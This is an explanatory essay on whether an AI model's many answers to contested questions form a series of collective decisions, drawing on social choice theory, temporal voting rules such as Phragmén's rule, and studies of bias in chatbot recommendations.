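# Whether an AI system's many interactions count as repeated collective decisions

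## How one AI model answers many people who disagree

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and a single model usually serves a very large and varied group of people. Users include students with homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for emotional support and non-native speakers who need a translation, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

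When a question has a known answer, a developer can aim to give everyone that answer. When people disagree about morals, politics or taste, no answer suits them all, and the developer decides, on purpose or by default, which views the model favours and how often. In its *Model Spec* (2025), the rulebook for the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI concedes that its default behaviours will not work for every user. Whether such a system treats people with different views fairly depends partly on whether its answers count as one long series of collective decisions, in which each group can have its turn, or as millions of separate interactions with individuals.

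### How a model produces an answer

A model takes in a message as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call this drawing "sampling". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the message and the tokens before it:

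P(answer | message) = P(token 1 | message) × P(token 2 | message, token 1) × …

The probability that a model's answer will favour a view is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that favour it. Every view therefore has some probability of appearing in reply to every question, whether or not anybody at the company chose that probability.

Sampling is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time, but often it is not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to the load on the servers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch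 affects that order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service, although no information passes from their conversations to the user's. This kind of variation is noise, and there is no reason to expect it to match how public opinion is divided.

### One set of weights, many separate conversations

Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. The company then runs the same weights for every user, and only the input text differs. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning each request has to include the full conversation so far. Anthropic is also testing a feature that keeps a conversation on the server for a short time, and some consumer products store memories about a user. These features mostly connect a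 person's messages with that person's earlier ones, and they do not let the model look up what it told everyone else.

A model that cannot see its other conversations cannot keep its answers fair by counting them, the way a committee chair can side with the minority three times after siding with the majority seven times. Unless the developer builds a way to keep count, the practical way to give a view 30% of the answers is to give it a 30% chance in each one, so that its share will approach 30% over many answers.

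People conflate three things when they talk about "what the AI answers". The **deployed policy** is the rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to each possible message. The model's weights and instructions determine this rule, so a company that replaces the model or edits the instructions deploys a new policy. A **conversation** is one user's connected exchange with the system, including earlier exchanges if the system remembers them. A **response** is one answer to one message.

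Developers already think in terms of policies for some purposes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, suggests imagining that 1,000 different users send the same message and looking for the best way to respond given all of them. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of the thousand are curious or want to stay safe, but a few may mean harm. Because one way of responding has to serve them all, Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". However, the exercise is about misuse, and it leaves open what to do when all the users mean well but disagree about the answer.

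The **unit of fairness** is the thing that has to be fair. If it is the policy, a one-sided answer to one person is acceptable as long as the answers are balanced overall. If it is the conversation, each user is owed fair treatment within their own exchange, whatever other users received. If it is the response, the strictest choice, every answer must represent the disagreement fairly, and a good answer elsewhere cannot make up for a bad one.

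### The 70/30 example

Suppose that 70% of people hold view A on a contested question, 30% hold view B, and an AI system must sometimes favour one view. The question might be whether a city should expand its car-free streets, an example from Wu and Bodhwani's survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

A model often doesn't have to pick a side. It can lay out the arguments on each side, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep its opinions on hot-button political issues to itself by default. But a user may insist on a one-word answer or a single recommendation, and an AI agent may have to pick an option to continue a task.

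Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Outright requests for a political verdict therefore seem rare, at least on voting. The second figure does not cover requests for a verdict on other contested matters, such as how strictly to bring up a child. A model can also favour a view without being asked to, through what it puts first or leaves out.

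If the system always answers A, nobody receives an answer that favours B, although three in ten people hold that view. It could instead choose at random for each message, answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time regardless of what the person asking believes. B would then get roughly its share of the answers, but some people who hold A would receive B, and many who hold B would still receive A.

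### Random dictatorship

The policy of answering A 70% of the time closely resembles a voting rule called **random dictatorship**, which picks one person at random and adopts that person's favourite option. Each option's chance of winning then equals its share of first choices, as *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) sets out. In the example, the result is the same as if a randomly chosen member of the public decided each answer.

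Random dictatorship has serious defenders despite its off-putting name. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) gives the basic argument that it offers everyone a chance of having their preferences respected, whereas an ordinary dictatorship ignores everyone except one person. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) summarises a 1977 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows that with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only rule under which no voter can gain by lying and no option ever wins if everyone prefers some other option to it. The same paper concedes that voters may not be keen to see the rule in use. The theorem matters less for the 70/30 example, because with only two options a plain majority vote also has both properties, and it would answer A every time.

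A better argument for the draw in this case is that it gives a minority influence in proportion to its size. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) compares random dictatorship with averaging, in which a designer combines everyone's preferences into one compromise. Under averaging, the minority has less influence than its share of the population even if everyone reports honestly. If people exaggerate strategically, the majority gets everything at any equilibrium. Under random dictatorship, a 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding the outcome, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate.

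Language models come closer to random dictatorship than their makers may have intended. Before a company turns a model into an assistant, the model mostly imitates the text in its training data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes such a model as an implicit random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote the text, weighted by how much they wrote. Companies then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their mathematical model of this process, the result is equivalent to picking at random, for each query, one of the people who supplied comparisons and following that person's choice. They also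 show that a single fixed model can match a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as one likes, and they call a model's randomness "a form of compromise between conflicting individuals".

Their proofs assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the answers, and the result on RLHF assumes that training and use involve the same mix of queries. More importantly here, "equivalent" refers to a measure of welfare that Wojtowicz and colleagues average over all the queries that reach the model, whether the person or someone else sent them. The proofs therefore treat the deployed policy as the unit from the outset. The average doesn't show how well the model serves a person who cares only about the answers they receive themselves.

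A random dictatorship also gives each person equal weight, regardless of how much they care. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss in total welfare can be enormous when a small group cares intensely and the majority hardly cares. They did not find that pattern in their four data sets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and "trolley problem" dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare.

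### Proportional sharing

**Proportional sharing** means that a group gets its way in a share of decisions roughly equal to its share of the people. A single yes-or-no decision can't be split 70/30, so the idea only makes sense for a series of decisions. For example, if ten housemates choose a film every week, and seven like comedies while three like westerns, watching a western about three weeks in ten gives each side its share.

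Running a random dictatorship repeatedly leads to roughly this result. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* includes a version in which people take turns as dictator, so everyone eventually chooses for the group. Researchers in temporal voting study rules for a series of decisions by the same voters, and look for ways to reach such shares with less reliance on luck. In all these cases the group stays the same, so a housemate who sits through a comedy one week is still there when the group watches a western.

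### Fair chances and fair results

Economists distinguish between **ex ante fairness**, which is fairness of the chances before a draw, and **ex post fairness**, which is fairness of the results after it. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains that ex post fairness in its strict form must hold however the draw turns out.

The standard example involves two people and one indivisible item. One of them will get nothing, but a lottery at least gives both a fair chance. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) adds a variation with two items. A lottery in which the winner takes both is still fair ex ante, but the result is unfair because each person could have received one item.

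Fair results alone are not enough either. In an example from *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (2026), Alice and Bob both want a single good, and the rule always gives it to Bob. This passes several standard ex post tests because they make allowances for indivisible goods. Alice can still object that she never had a chance, which a coin flip would have given her. People who hold B have much the same complaint against a system that always answers A.

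Answering A 70% of the time meets that complaint ex ante. Whether it is also fair ex post depends on what counts as the result. A single answer is like the single item, which one side gets and the other does not. The full record of a million answers is more like a large pile of items, and a 70/30 policy will almost certainly divide it in something close to those proportions. (Chance could still run against B the whole way through, but with that many independent draws the possibility is remote.)

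### Three kinds of pluralism

Writers on AI have their own terms for these matters, many of them from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Under **Overton pluralism**, a model sets out all the reasonable views together. Under **steerable pluralism**, a model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies. Under **distributional pluralism**, a model gives each view in proportion to the share of a reference population that holds it.

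Answering A 70% of the time applies distributional pluralism to the example. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for tasks such as simulating a population or trying out a survey, where the researcher wants the mix of answers. Using it to choose what advice to give a person goes beyond those tasks. They also point out that it is unclear whose opinions a general-purpose model should match, and that random variation is undesirable when someone needs tight control over the model's behavior. Overton pluralism avoids the random draw, but it needs room for a long answer.

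Today's assistants may not behave like the 70/30 policy. Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that standard training methods, including RLHF, may reduce distributional pluralism. This evidence fits poorly with the lottery that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive, and it suggests that a real assistant may be closer to always answering A.

A model can also match the population overall and still answer particular people poorly. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that answers A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% of the time for the second still answers A half the time overall, which matches the population perfectly. They add that matching a population does not guarantee a suitable response for any individual user.

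### One series or many separate answers

An AI system's many answers count as repeated collective decisions if each one settles something for the same group of people and the results add up for each member. Askell and colleagues come close to this idea when they write that Claude is in "an unusually repeated game" because it deals with so many people. They mean that a single lie can damage trust in later conversations, which does not show that a later answer can compensate someone for an earlier one.

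If the answers form such a series, answering A 70% of the time gives people who hold B a share of the answers roughly proportional to their numbers, while always answering A lets the same majority win every time. If each conversation stands alone, the 70/30 policy is a **one-shot gamble**, because whoever loses the draw has no later draws to make up for it. A user who asks about car-free streets once and receives one view gains nothing when a stranger receives the other. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so testing its outputs cannot settle which description is right.

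## What makes a series of decisions repeated and collective

The housemates choosing films can take turns because the same people are there every week. Researchers in temporal voting have defined what a group can fairly expect from a series of shared decisions, and their proofs show what else must be true for taking turns to be fair.

### The temporal voting model

Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, describe decisions that come in rounds. Each round has a set of alternatives, and each voter approves some of them. A voting rule then selects one alternative. The alternatives and the approvals can change from round to round, but the voters stay the same. A voter's utility is a simple count:

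utility of a voter = number of rounds in which the voter approves the decision

The usual method is to choose the alternative with the most approvals in every round. If 51% of the voters always vote alike, they win every decision. A minority can also win every time. *Online Temporal Voting* (Borodin and Lueger, 2026) gives the example of a group of friends in which a third always want pizza and the others hate it but cannot agree on anything else, so everybody eats pizza every week.

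### What a group deserves

The basic requirement of Chandak and colleagues is that any group of α% of the voters that agrees in every round must approve at least α% of the decisions. A group "agrees" in a round if its members all approve at least one alternative in common. The group approves a decision if at least one member does, and this can be a different member each time. The requirement covers every such group, so nobody has to name the groups in advance.

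The stronger form covers groups that agree only some of the time. A group of α% that agrees in a fraction β of the rounds must approve at least β × α% of the decisions. Rounds cannot be split, so the exact number is rounded down:

decisions the group deserves = ⌊rounds in which it agrees × members ÷ all voters⌋

In an example from Hazon, Schmerler and Teh's *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), a group that makes up a quarter of the voters and agrees in twelve rounds deserves at least three decisions. Those decisions can fall in any rounds, including ones in which the group disagrees. This requirement is called proportional justified representation (PJR).

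Under PJR, individual members of a group can still approve fewer decisions than the group deserves. Chandak and colleagues give an example with four voters and eight rounds, in which voter 1 always approves options a and b, and voter 2 always approves a and c. Together they are half the voters and they agree on a, so they deserve four decisions. Selecting b twice and c twice satisfies PJR, but each of the two voters approves only two of those decisions. A stricter axiom, extended justified representation (EJR), requires at least one member of the group to approve four decisions. The two axioms don't differ in the 70/30 example, because every decision there pleases either all the B supporters or none of them.

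### Phragmén's rule over ten rounds

In 1894, the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed a method for electing members of parliament that also works for a series of decisions. *Phragmén Rules for Degressive and Regressive Proportionality* (2022) describes it in terms of virtual credits. All voters earn credit at the same steady rate. Each decision costs one credit, and the supporters of an option buy it as soon as they have one credit between them, which resets their balances to zero.

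Suppose seven voters always want A, three always want B, and there are ten decisions to make. If each voter earns one credit per unit of time, the A voters together earn seven, so they can buy a decision at times 1/7, 2/7, 3/7 and so on. The B voters together earn three, so they can buy a decision at times 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

| Decision | Time | Winner | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
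| 1 | 1/7 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/7 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | B | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3/7 | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4/7 | A | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 2/3 | B | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 5/7 | A | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 6/7 | A | 6 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | A and B, in either order | 7 | 3 |

A wins seven decisions and B wins three, without a lottery. (The "time" is only bookkeeping and has nothing to do with how long the rounds last.)

The credit version has a problem if the alternatives change, because the supporters of a new option may already have saved more than it costs. Chandak and colleagues therefore use a version with loads, which *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) presents as equivalent to the credit version for electing committees. Each decision puts a load of one on its supporters, and the rule selects the option that would leave the supporters who share this load with the lowest load each. In the first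 round, choosing A would leave each A voter with a load of 1/7, while choosing B would leave each B voter with 1/3, so A wins.

Loads also show why B must win three times. Suppose B had won at most twice in ten rounds. The three B voters would then carry a total load of at most two, and one more B decision would bring them to at most one each. The rule passes over B only if choosing A keeps each A voter's load at or below one, so the seven A voters can account for at most seven A decisions. But A would have won at least eight times, which is a contradiction. Chandak and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR for every group. Because the rule never looks ahead, the guarantee holds after each round as well as at the end.

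If the series stops after round one, however, the majority has won the only decision. This does not violate PJR, because 30% of one decision rounds down to zero, and B does not deserve a decision until round four. Teh (2026) points out in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* that when there are fewer rounds than voters, a rule can satisfy axioms like PJR while ignoring some voters in every round. For a single decision, Phragmén's rule selects the option with the most supporters, whereas a random draw would give B a 30% chance.

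### Stronger guarantees and what they cost

The guarantees a rule can provide depend on how much information it has about later rounds. Phragmén's rule requires none. The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a fixed budget at the start and requires the number of rounds in advance. It satisfies EJR for groups that agree in every round. Proportional Approval Voting considers all the rounds at once and counts a voter's first win as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. It satisfies EJR in full, and Chandak and colleagues report a later proof that no rule can do this if it receives the voters' preferences one round at a time.

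*Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) introduces two axioms that are stronger than EJR and can always be satisfied. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) identifies an axiom that implies both, and gives efficient methods for finding a series of decisions that satisfies it and for checking whether a given series does.

These axioms matter most for groups whose members have similar but not identical tastes. Teh imagines an AI assistant planning a week of activities for a group in which some people like concerts and others like exhibitions. A good programme gives each person several activities they enjoy, even if no single activity pleases everyone. When every voter sticks to one option, Teh's axiom only requires each option to win its proportional share of rounds, rounded down. For ten rounds of the 70/30 example,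 that again means seven wins for one option and three for the other, which Phragmén's rule already provides.

Rankings are harder to handle than approvals. Hazon and colleagues begin with annotators who rank a language model's responses so that developers can train it further. If half the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious, choosing the most popular response every time would train the model only on concise ones. A proportional rule would sometimes choose the detailed or cautious response instead. But a ranking does not show which responses an annotator finds acceptable, so Hazon and colleagues look for results that are proportional wherever the cutoff for acceptability is placed. They prove that no rule can always achieve EJR for every possible cutoff.

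Proportionality can also reduce total satisfaction. In the 70/30 example, ten A decisions produce 70 approvals, seven from each round. Seven A decisions and three B decisions produce 58, about 17% fewer. In the worst case the loss can be much greater. Teh's study of this loss considers an axiom weaker than PJR, under which any sufficiently large group that agrees often enough deserves just one decision. The loss from that axiom fades as the number of rounds grows, but the loss from PJR and stronger axioms can persist in a long series.

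### The same voters throughout

The promise of seven and three is valuable to the voters only if the same people vote throughout and each outcome binds all of them. The results must also add up for each person, the stakes must be roughly comparable, and there must be a record of past decisions. Each condition follows from how Chandak and colleagues' model works or from what its guarantee is supposed to achieve, though their paper does not list the conditions this way.

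Ten friends who go out together every week meet the first condition. If a club instead has ten entirely new members every week, seven of whom want A and three of whom want B, nobody carries a load from an earlier week. Every week is then a first round, and Phragmén's rule selects A every time.

The club could instead keep one running account for all B supporters. B would then win about three weeks in ten, but different people would enjoy those weeks from the ones who had sat through A. The share would belong to B supporters as a group, so a B supporter who came only once, in an A week, would get nothing from it.

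Most real groups fall between the friends and this club, with a stable membership and patchy attendance. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulates such a group with 20 voters, a majority of 14 and a minority of 6. The voters chose among five alternatives in each of 50 rounds, and each typically approved about two. Shah and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times, with full attendance and with random absences, and counted an absent voter as approving nothing.

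Under Phragmén's rule, voters who miss a round take on no load, so when they return they have more influence than voters who attended every round, even if they would have liked the decisions they missed. In the test, absences under this rule led to longer dry spells, which are runs of rounds in which a voter approves none of the decisions. They also made influence over the decisions somewhat more equal, though still less equal than under two other rules, Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota. Absences had a worse effect on those two rules, lengthening dry spells and making influence less equal.

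Voters' shares changed little relative to what they deserved. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is because majority and minority members were equally likely to be absent. Equal absence may be too optimistic an assumption for real groups. Lackner and Maly (2021) note in *Perpetual Voting* that people who keep losing may stop taking part, which would concentrate absences in the minority.

Shah and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a model learns each person's preferences from past votes and votes on their behalf when they are away. This kept the results fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, when the models had too little to learn from. The method assumes that preferences do not change. It also relies on people coming back, because someone who visits once leaves almost no voting history and is not there to benefit from later decisions.

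### An outcome that binds everyone

The friends' weekly outing is a collective decision because they all go to the same place. If those who want curry can eat across the road while the others have pizza, nobody has to give anything up, so they have no reason to take turns.

In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) distinguish private goods, which benefit only the person who receives them, from public decisions, which have one outcome for everybody. Their example is a couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to have dinner. Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If they go to an Indian restaurant, Alice may be disappointed, but it makes little sense for her to envy Bob, because she would still be at an Indian restaurant if they swapped places.

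Handing out private goods can still be a collective decision if the goods are scarce. Conitzer and colleagues treat it as a special case of collective decision-making in which each alternative gives the item to one person and is worth nothing to the others. A club with one spare concert ticket a week is deciding for all its members, since giving the ticket to one person means nobody else can have it. If the club has a ticket for everyone who wants one, giving one member a ticket doesn't deprive the others, and they don't need to take turns.

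### Results that add up, with similar stakes

Taking turns also assumes that a win in one round can make up for a loss in another. Conitzer et al. and Chandak et al. both calculate a person's total by adding up their results from each round. So Bob may agree to an Italian dinner if he can pick the film afterwards.

The benefits of some decisions do not add up like this. An orchestra with ten rehearsals before a concert could spend seven on one symphony and three on another, but the players who wanted the second symphony would gain little if three rehearsals were too few to prepare it. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that in many applications the decisions are not fully separable.

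A total also doesn't show the order of the results. Three B weeks at the end of a ten-week season count the same as three spread through it, though the wait may feel very different. Lackner and Maly treat a limit on dry spells as a separate requirement. They prove that a rule cannot guarantee any such limit if each person's weight depends only on how many times that person has won, because a long winning streak can lead to a losing streak of any length.

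The basic model also counts every decision equally. Suppose the ten friends choose nine lunches and one summer holiday, and the three B supporters win three of the lunches. Winning 30% of the decisions satisfies the axiom, but they may reasonably feel that they lost the only decision that mattered. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) observes that voters rarely consider all issues equally important and often disagree about which ones matter.

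One way to take importance into account is "storable votes", which let people save votes for the decisions they care about most, although Lackner and Maly point out that the result then depends on how strategically people use them. *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities* (2026) extends Phragmén's approach so that voters can save their credits when they may soon have enough for a better option. This makes it less necessary for decisions to have equal stakes, but somebody has to find out how much each person cares about each option.

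### A record of past decisions

To give people their turn, a group has to know who has already had one. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) gives the example of eight friends who have dinner together every weekend. Five always want pizza and three always want curry. Under one rule, a person who has been satisfied s times has a vote worth 1/(1 + s). Pizza wins the first week by 5 to 3. The pizza lovers' votes are then worth half as much, so curry wins the second week by 3 to 2.5. Over every eight weeks, pizza wins five times and curry three. If the friends forget each week who has been satisfied, every vote is worth 1 again and pizza always wins.

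The record can be simple. A group with a fixed rota only needs to know whose turn it is to choose. Borodin and Lueger prove that such a rota satisfies PJR apart from a shortfall that does not grow with the number of rounds. A group that plans the whole series in advance, as in Teh's week of activities, can use the plan as its record.

More detailed records give people a reason to cheat. In an example from Borodin and Lueger, three voters all like the same option in round one and want three different options in round two. Under Phragmén's rule, the third voter can pretend to dislike the popular option in round one. That option still wins, but only the other two voters carry its load, so the third voter gets to decide round two. Lying never helps anyone under the rota.

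### The Moral Machine experiment

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each respondent answered only 13 questions, too few to model one person's views accurately, so the researchers trained a separate model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 responses and used these models as the voters. For comparison, they also trained a combined model on 100 responses from each country.

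Chandak and colleagues ran each test 1,000 times, with 100 rounds per run and 50 to 200 alternatives per round. When they picked the alternatives at random, the country models mostly agreed, and nearly all the rules performed about equally well. They then restricted the alternatives to the 500 that the models disagreed about most, out of a pool of 240,000. The table shows average results for one version of this harder test, with 100 alternatives per round and each country approving only its favourite. Utility is the share of decisions that a country approves, and the Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning all countries do equally well.

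| Method | Average utility | Utility at the 25th percentile | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Proportional Approval Voting | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Phragmén's rule | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Method of Equal Shares | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Quota | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Perpetual Consensus | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
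| Countries take turns | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Chandak and colleagues describe the proportional rules as much more equal, but in this version the improvement is small. Phragmén's rule raises utility at the 25th percentile by 0.02 and lowers average utility by 0.08 compared with letting the most approved option win. Taking turns does badly partly because 100 rounds are too few for 197 countries, so almost half of them never get a turn.

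The combined model made the same choice as the most-approvals rule in 87% of rounds, but agreed with the proportional rules in only 61% to 76%. Although it was trained on equal numbers of responses from every country, it mostly favored the largest bloc instead of blending the countries' views in proportion. The model always chose the alternative it rated highest, so the experiment does not show what would happen if it sampled its answers at random.

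The experiment's design also meets the conditions for taking turns, since the same 197 models vote in every round, every dilemma counts equally, and the software tracks the results. The experiment can therefore compare voting rules, but it cannot show whether the people of those countries share a stake in 100 hypothetical crashes. Chandak and colleagues do not claim that they do. They say they chose the Moral Machine because the data set was convenient, not because they consider self-driving car ethics a promising use for their rules.

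## Who has a stake in an AI system's answers

AI conversations have no fixed set of voters like the one that Chandak and colleagues built into their experiment. Anyone who treats an AI system's answers as repeated collective decisions therefore has to show that real people have a stake in the whole series. The argument could run as follows:

1. Each answer to a contested question favours some options over others.
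2. The same people have a stake in all the answers.
3. The results add up for each of those people.
4. When people share a series of decisions like this, each group deserves a share of the decisions in proportion to its size.

If all four premises are true, a group that makes up 30% of the people deserves about 30% of the answers. Two works come close to this argument, one about training a model and the other about using it.

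### Training prompts as rounds

Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), applies temporal voting to RLHF, the training method in which people compare a model's answers. Each training prompt is a round, the possible responses are the alternatives, and the raters are the voters. If 60% of the raters strongly dislike emojis, 40% enjoy them, and a developer combines the rankings separately for each prompt, responses without emojis win every time. A proportional rule takes into account how each rater responded to other prompts, so it would favour emojis on about 40% of prompts.

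Peters is responding to a proposal by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). They suggest that several people rank the responses to each prompt and that developers train on the combined ranking. This makes the voting rule explicit, but nothing links one prompt to the next.

Linking them would require new data, because developers would have to record which rater made which judgment, and each rater can judge only a small number of prompts. Peters also warns that proportionality may be lost later in training. The next step is usually to train a reward model, a program that learns from the rankings how to score responses. If emoji-free responses ranked first for 60% of prompts and the reward model detected no pattern in the rest, it would give emoji-free responses the higher score. Training the language model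 only to maximise that score would then remove emojis altogether. Emojis are more likely to survive in the other 40% if those prompts have something in common, such as a casual tone.

### The university that never appears

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, start with the finished system. They treat it as a social choice function, a rule that takes people's preferences and selects an outcome:

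f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

X is the user's message, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the answer. The example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students find a degree. The educational authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want it to feature their own agenda prominently. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot lists the country's top three computer science degrees.

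A list of three always leaves somebody out. Bachmann and colleagues therefore extend the model to a sequence of messages and answers, and ask whether the system systematically disregards anyone over time. If the chatbot repeatedly omits a university that offers suitable programmes, they say this breaches temporal fairness. For groups, they cite the usual standard that x% of the stakeholders, suitably weighted, should be able to influence at least x% of the decisions.

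In this example, the student only supplies the question and is not one of the ten stakeholders, although Bachmann and colleagues define stakeholders as everyone the system affects, often including the public at large. The example makes a good case that the answers form a series for the universities, but leaves open whether they do for students. The formula also describes how a system could work, and many current systems cannot take in stakeholders' preferences. Describing such a system as a social choice function does not by itself give anyone a claim on its answers.

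### Whether every answer takes a side

The argument assumes that each answer favours some options over others. A model can often set out both sides or decline to choose, but even a list of three degrees leaves out a fourth, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out that any single answer to a controversial question will omit relevant considerations on one side. The assumption therefore holds to varying extents, from a one-word verdict that takes a side completely to a careful overview that may do so only slightly.

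On questions of fact, a group of raters does not deserve a share of the answers proportional to its size. Peters notes that raters' preferences mix objective judgments of quality with taste and values. If 30% of raters prefer a response that gives the wrong date for a battle, they do not deserve the wrong date in 30% of the answers. A developer would have to separate contested questions from settled ones before calculating anyone's share, and people will disagree about how to classify some questions.

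### Universities, authors and parties

Whether the same people have a stake in all of an AI system's answers depends on the kind of stake. Researchers who study recommender systems, which suggest products, films or jobs, have faced a similar problem. *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation* (2017) distinguishes fairness to consumers, who receive recommendations, from fairness to providers, who hope to appear in them. *Multi-stakeholder Recommendation and its Connection to Multi-sided Fairness* (Burke, 2019) adds a category for "side stakeholders". An AI system's answers likewise matter in different ways to the users who receive them, the universities, authors and parties they mention, and the wider public.

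For a university, the series of answers is a repeated decision because the same university is affected whoever asks, and a mention in one answer can make up for an omission from another. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) observes that suppliers usually do not care which consumers see their products, as long as likely buyers do. Authors are in a similar position when people ask for reading suggestions. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) notes that these suggestions can influence which research gets read and cited.

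Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, worked out what fairness over such a series could mean. People pay most attention to the top of a list, so two almost equally good candidates can receive very different amounts of attention, and no single ranking can correct this. Biega and colleagues add up attention and relevance over many rankings, including rankings for different users, and require the same ratio for every candidate:

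total attention ÷ total relevance = the same for everyone

Suppose two universities suit a certain type of student equally well, and first place attracts 80% of the attention while second place attracts 20%. If the order never changes, one university gets four times as much attention as the other. If they swap places in every other answer, each gets half. The method keeps a running total and reorders each new list to reduce the imbalance, so it does not need a lottery. It also limits how much reordering can lower a list's quality, because making the lists fairer to providers can give the person searching worse results.

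Some models seem to leave out the same universities repeatedly. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three open models to suggest universities for 360 imaginary students of different genders, nationalities and economic classes, and ran each query ten times. Between 52% and 80% of the suggested universities were in the United States or the United Kingdom. About 3% of the universities in the paper's reference ranking are in India, but two of the three models suggested none of them in reply to the standard request. The models are old and have only seven or eight billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to current assistants.

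Political parties have the same kind of stake. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with two established online voting guides. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Several other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched the party's perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025).

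It is less clear how large a share each provider deserves. Biega and colleagues base it on relevance, whereas under the x% standard it depends on a group's share of the stakeholders. Eight of the ten stakeholders in the student chatbot example are institutions, but it would be strange to conclude they deserve 80% of the influence over what students read. Weighting the stakeholders could correct this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

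A shared series does not automatically call for proportional sharing either. Bachmann and colleagues also discuss the majority criterion, under which a system should not give an answer if most stakeholders prefer another available one. When 70% prefer A to B, this criterion rules out B every time, while proportional sharing requires B about three times in ten, so a system cannot meet both standards. The best defense of proportional sharing is that the majority criterion suits a single decision but lets the same majority win everything over a long series. This is a moral claim about sharing power, and the theorems of temporal voting show how to satisfy it but do not prove it.

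### Users and private answers

A user mainly receives answers to their own questions, and the answers other people receive do not add to that user's total. It is therefore doubtful that all users have a stake in all the answers, or that the results add up for each user.

One reply is that many users care what the system tells other people. Someone who believes B may well object to a system that tells everyone else A. But this concern is mostly about what other people will believe and do, so it is part of the public's stake.

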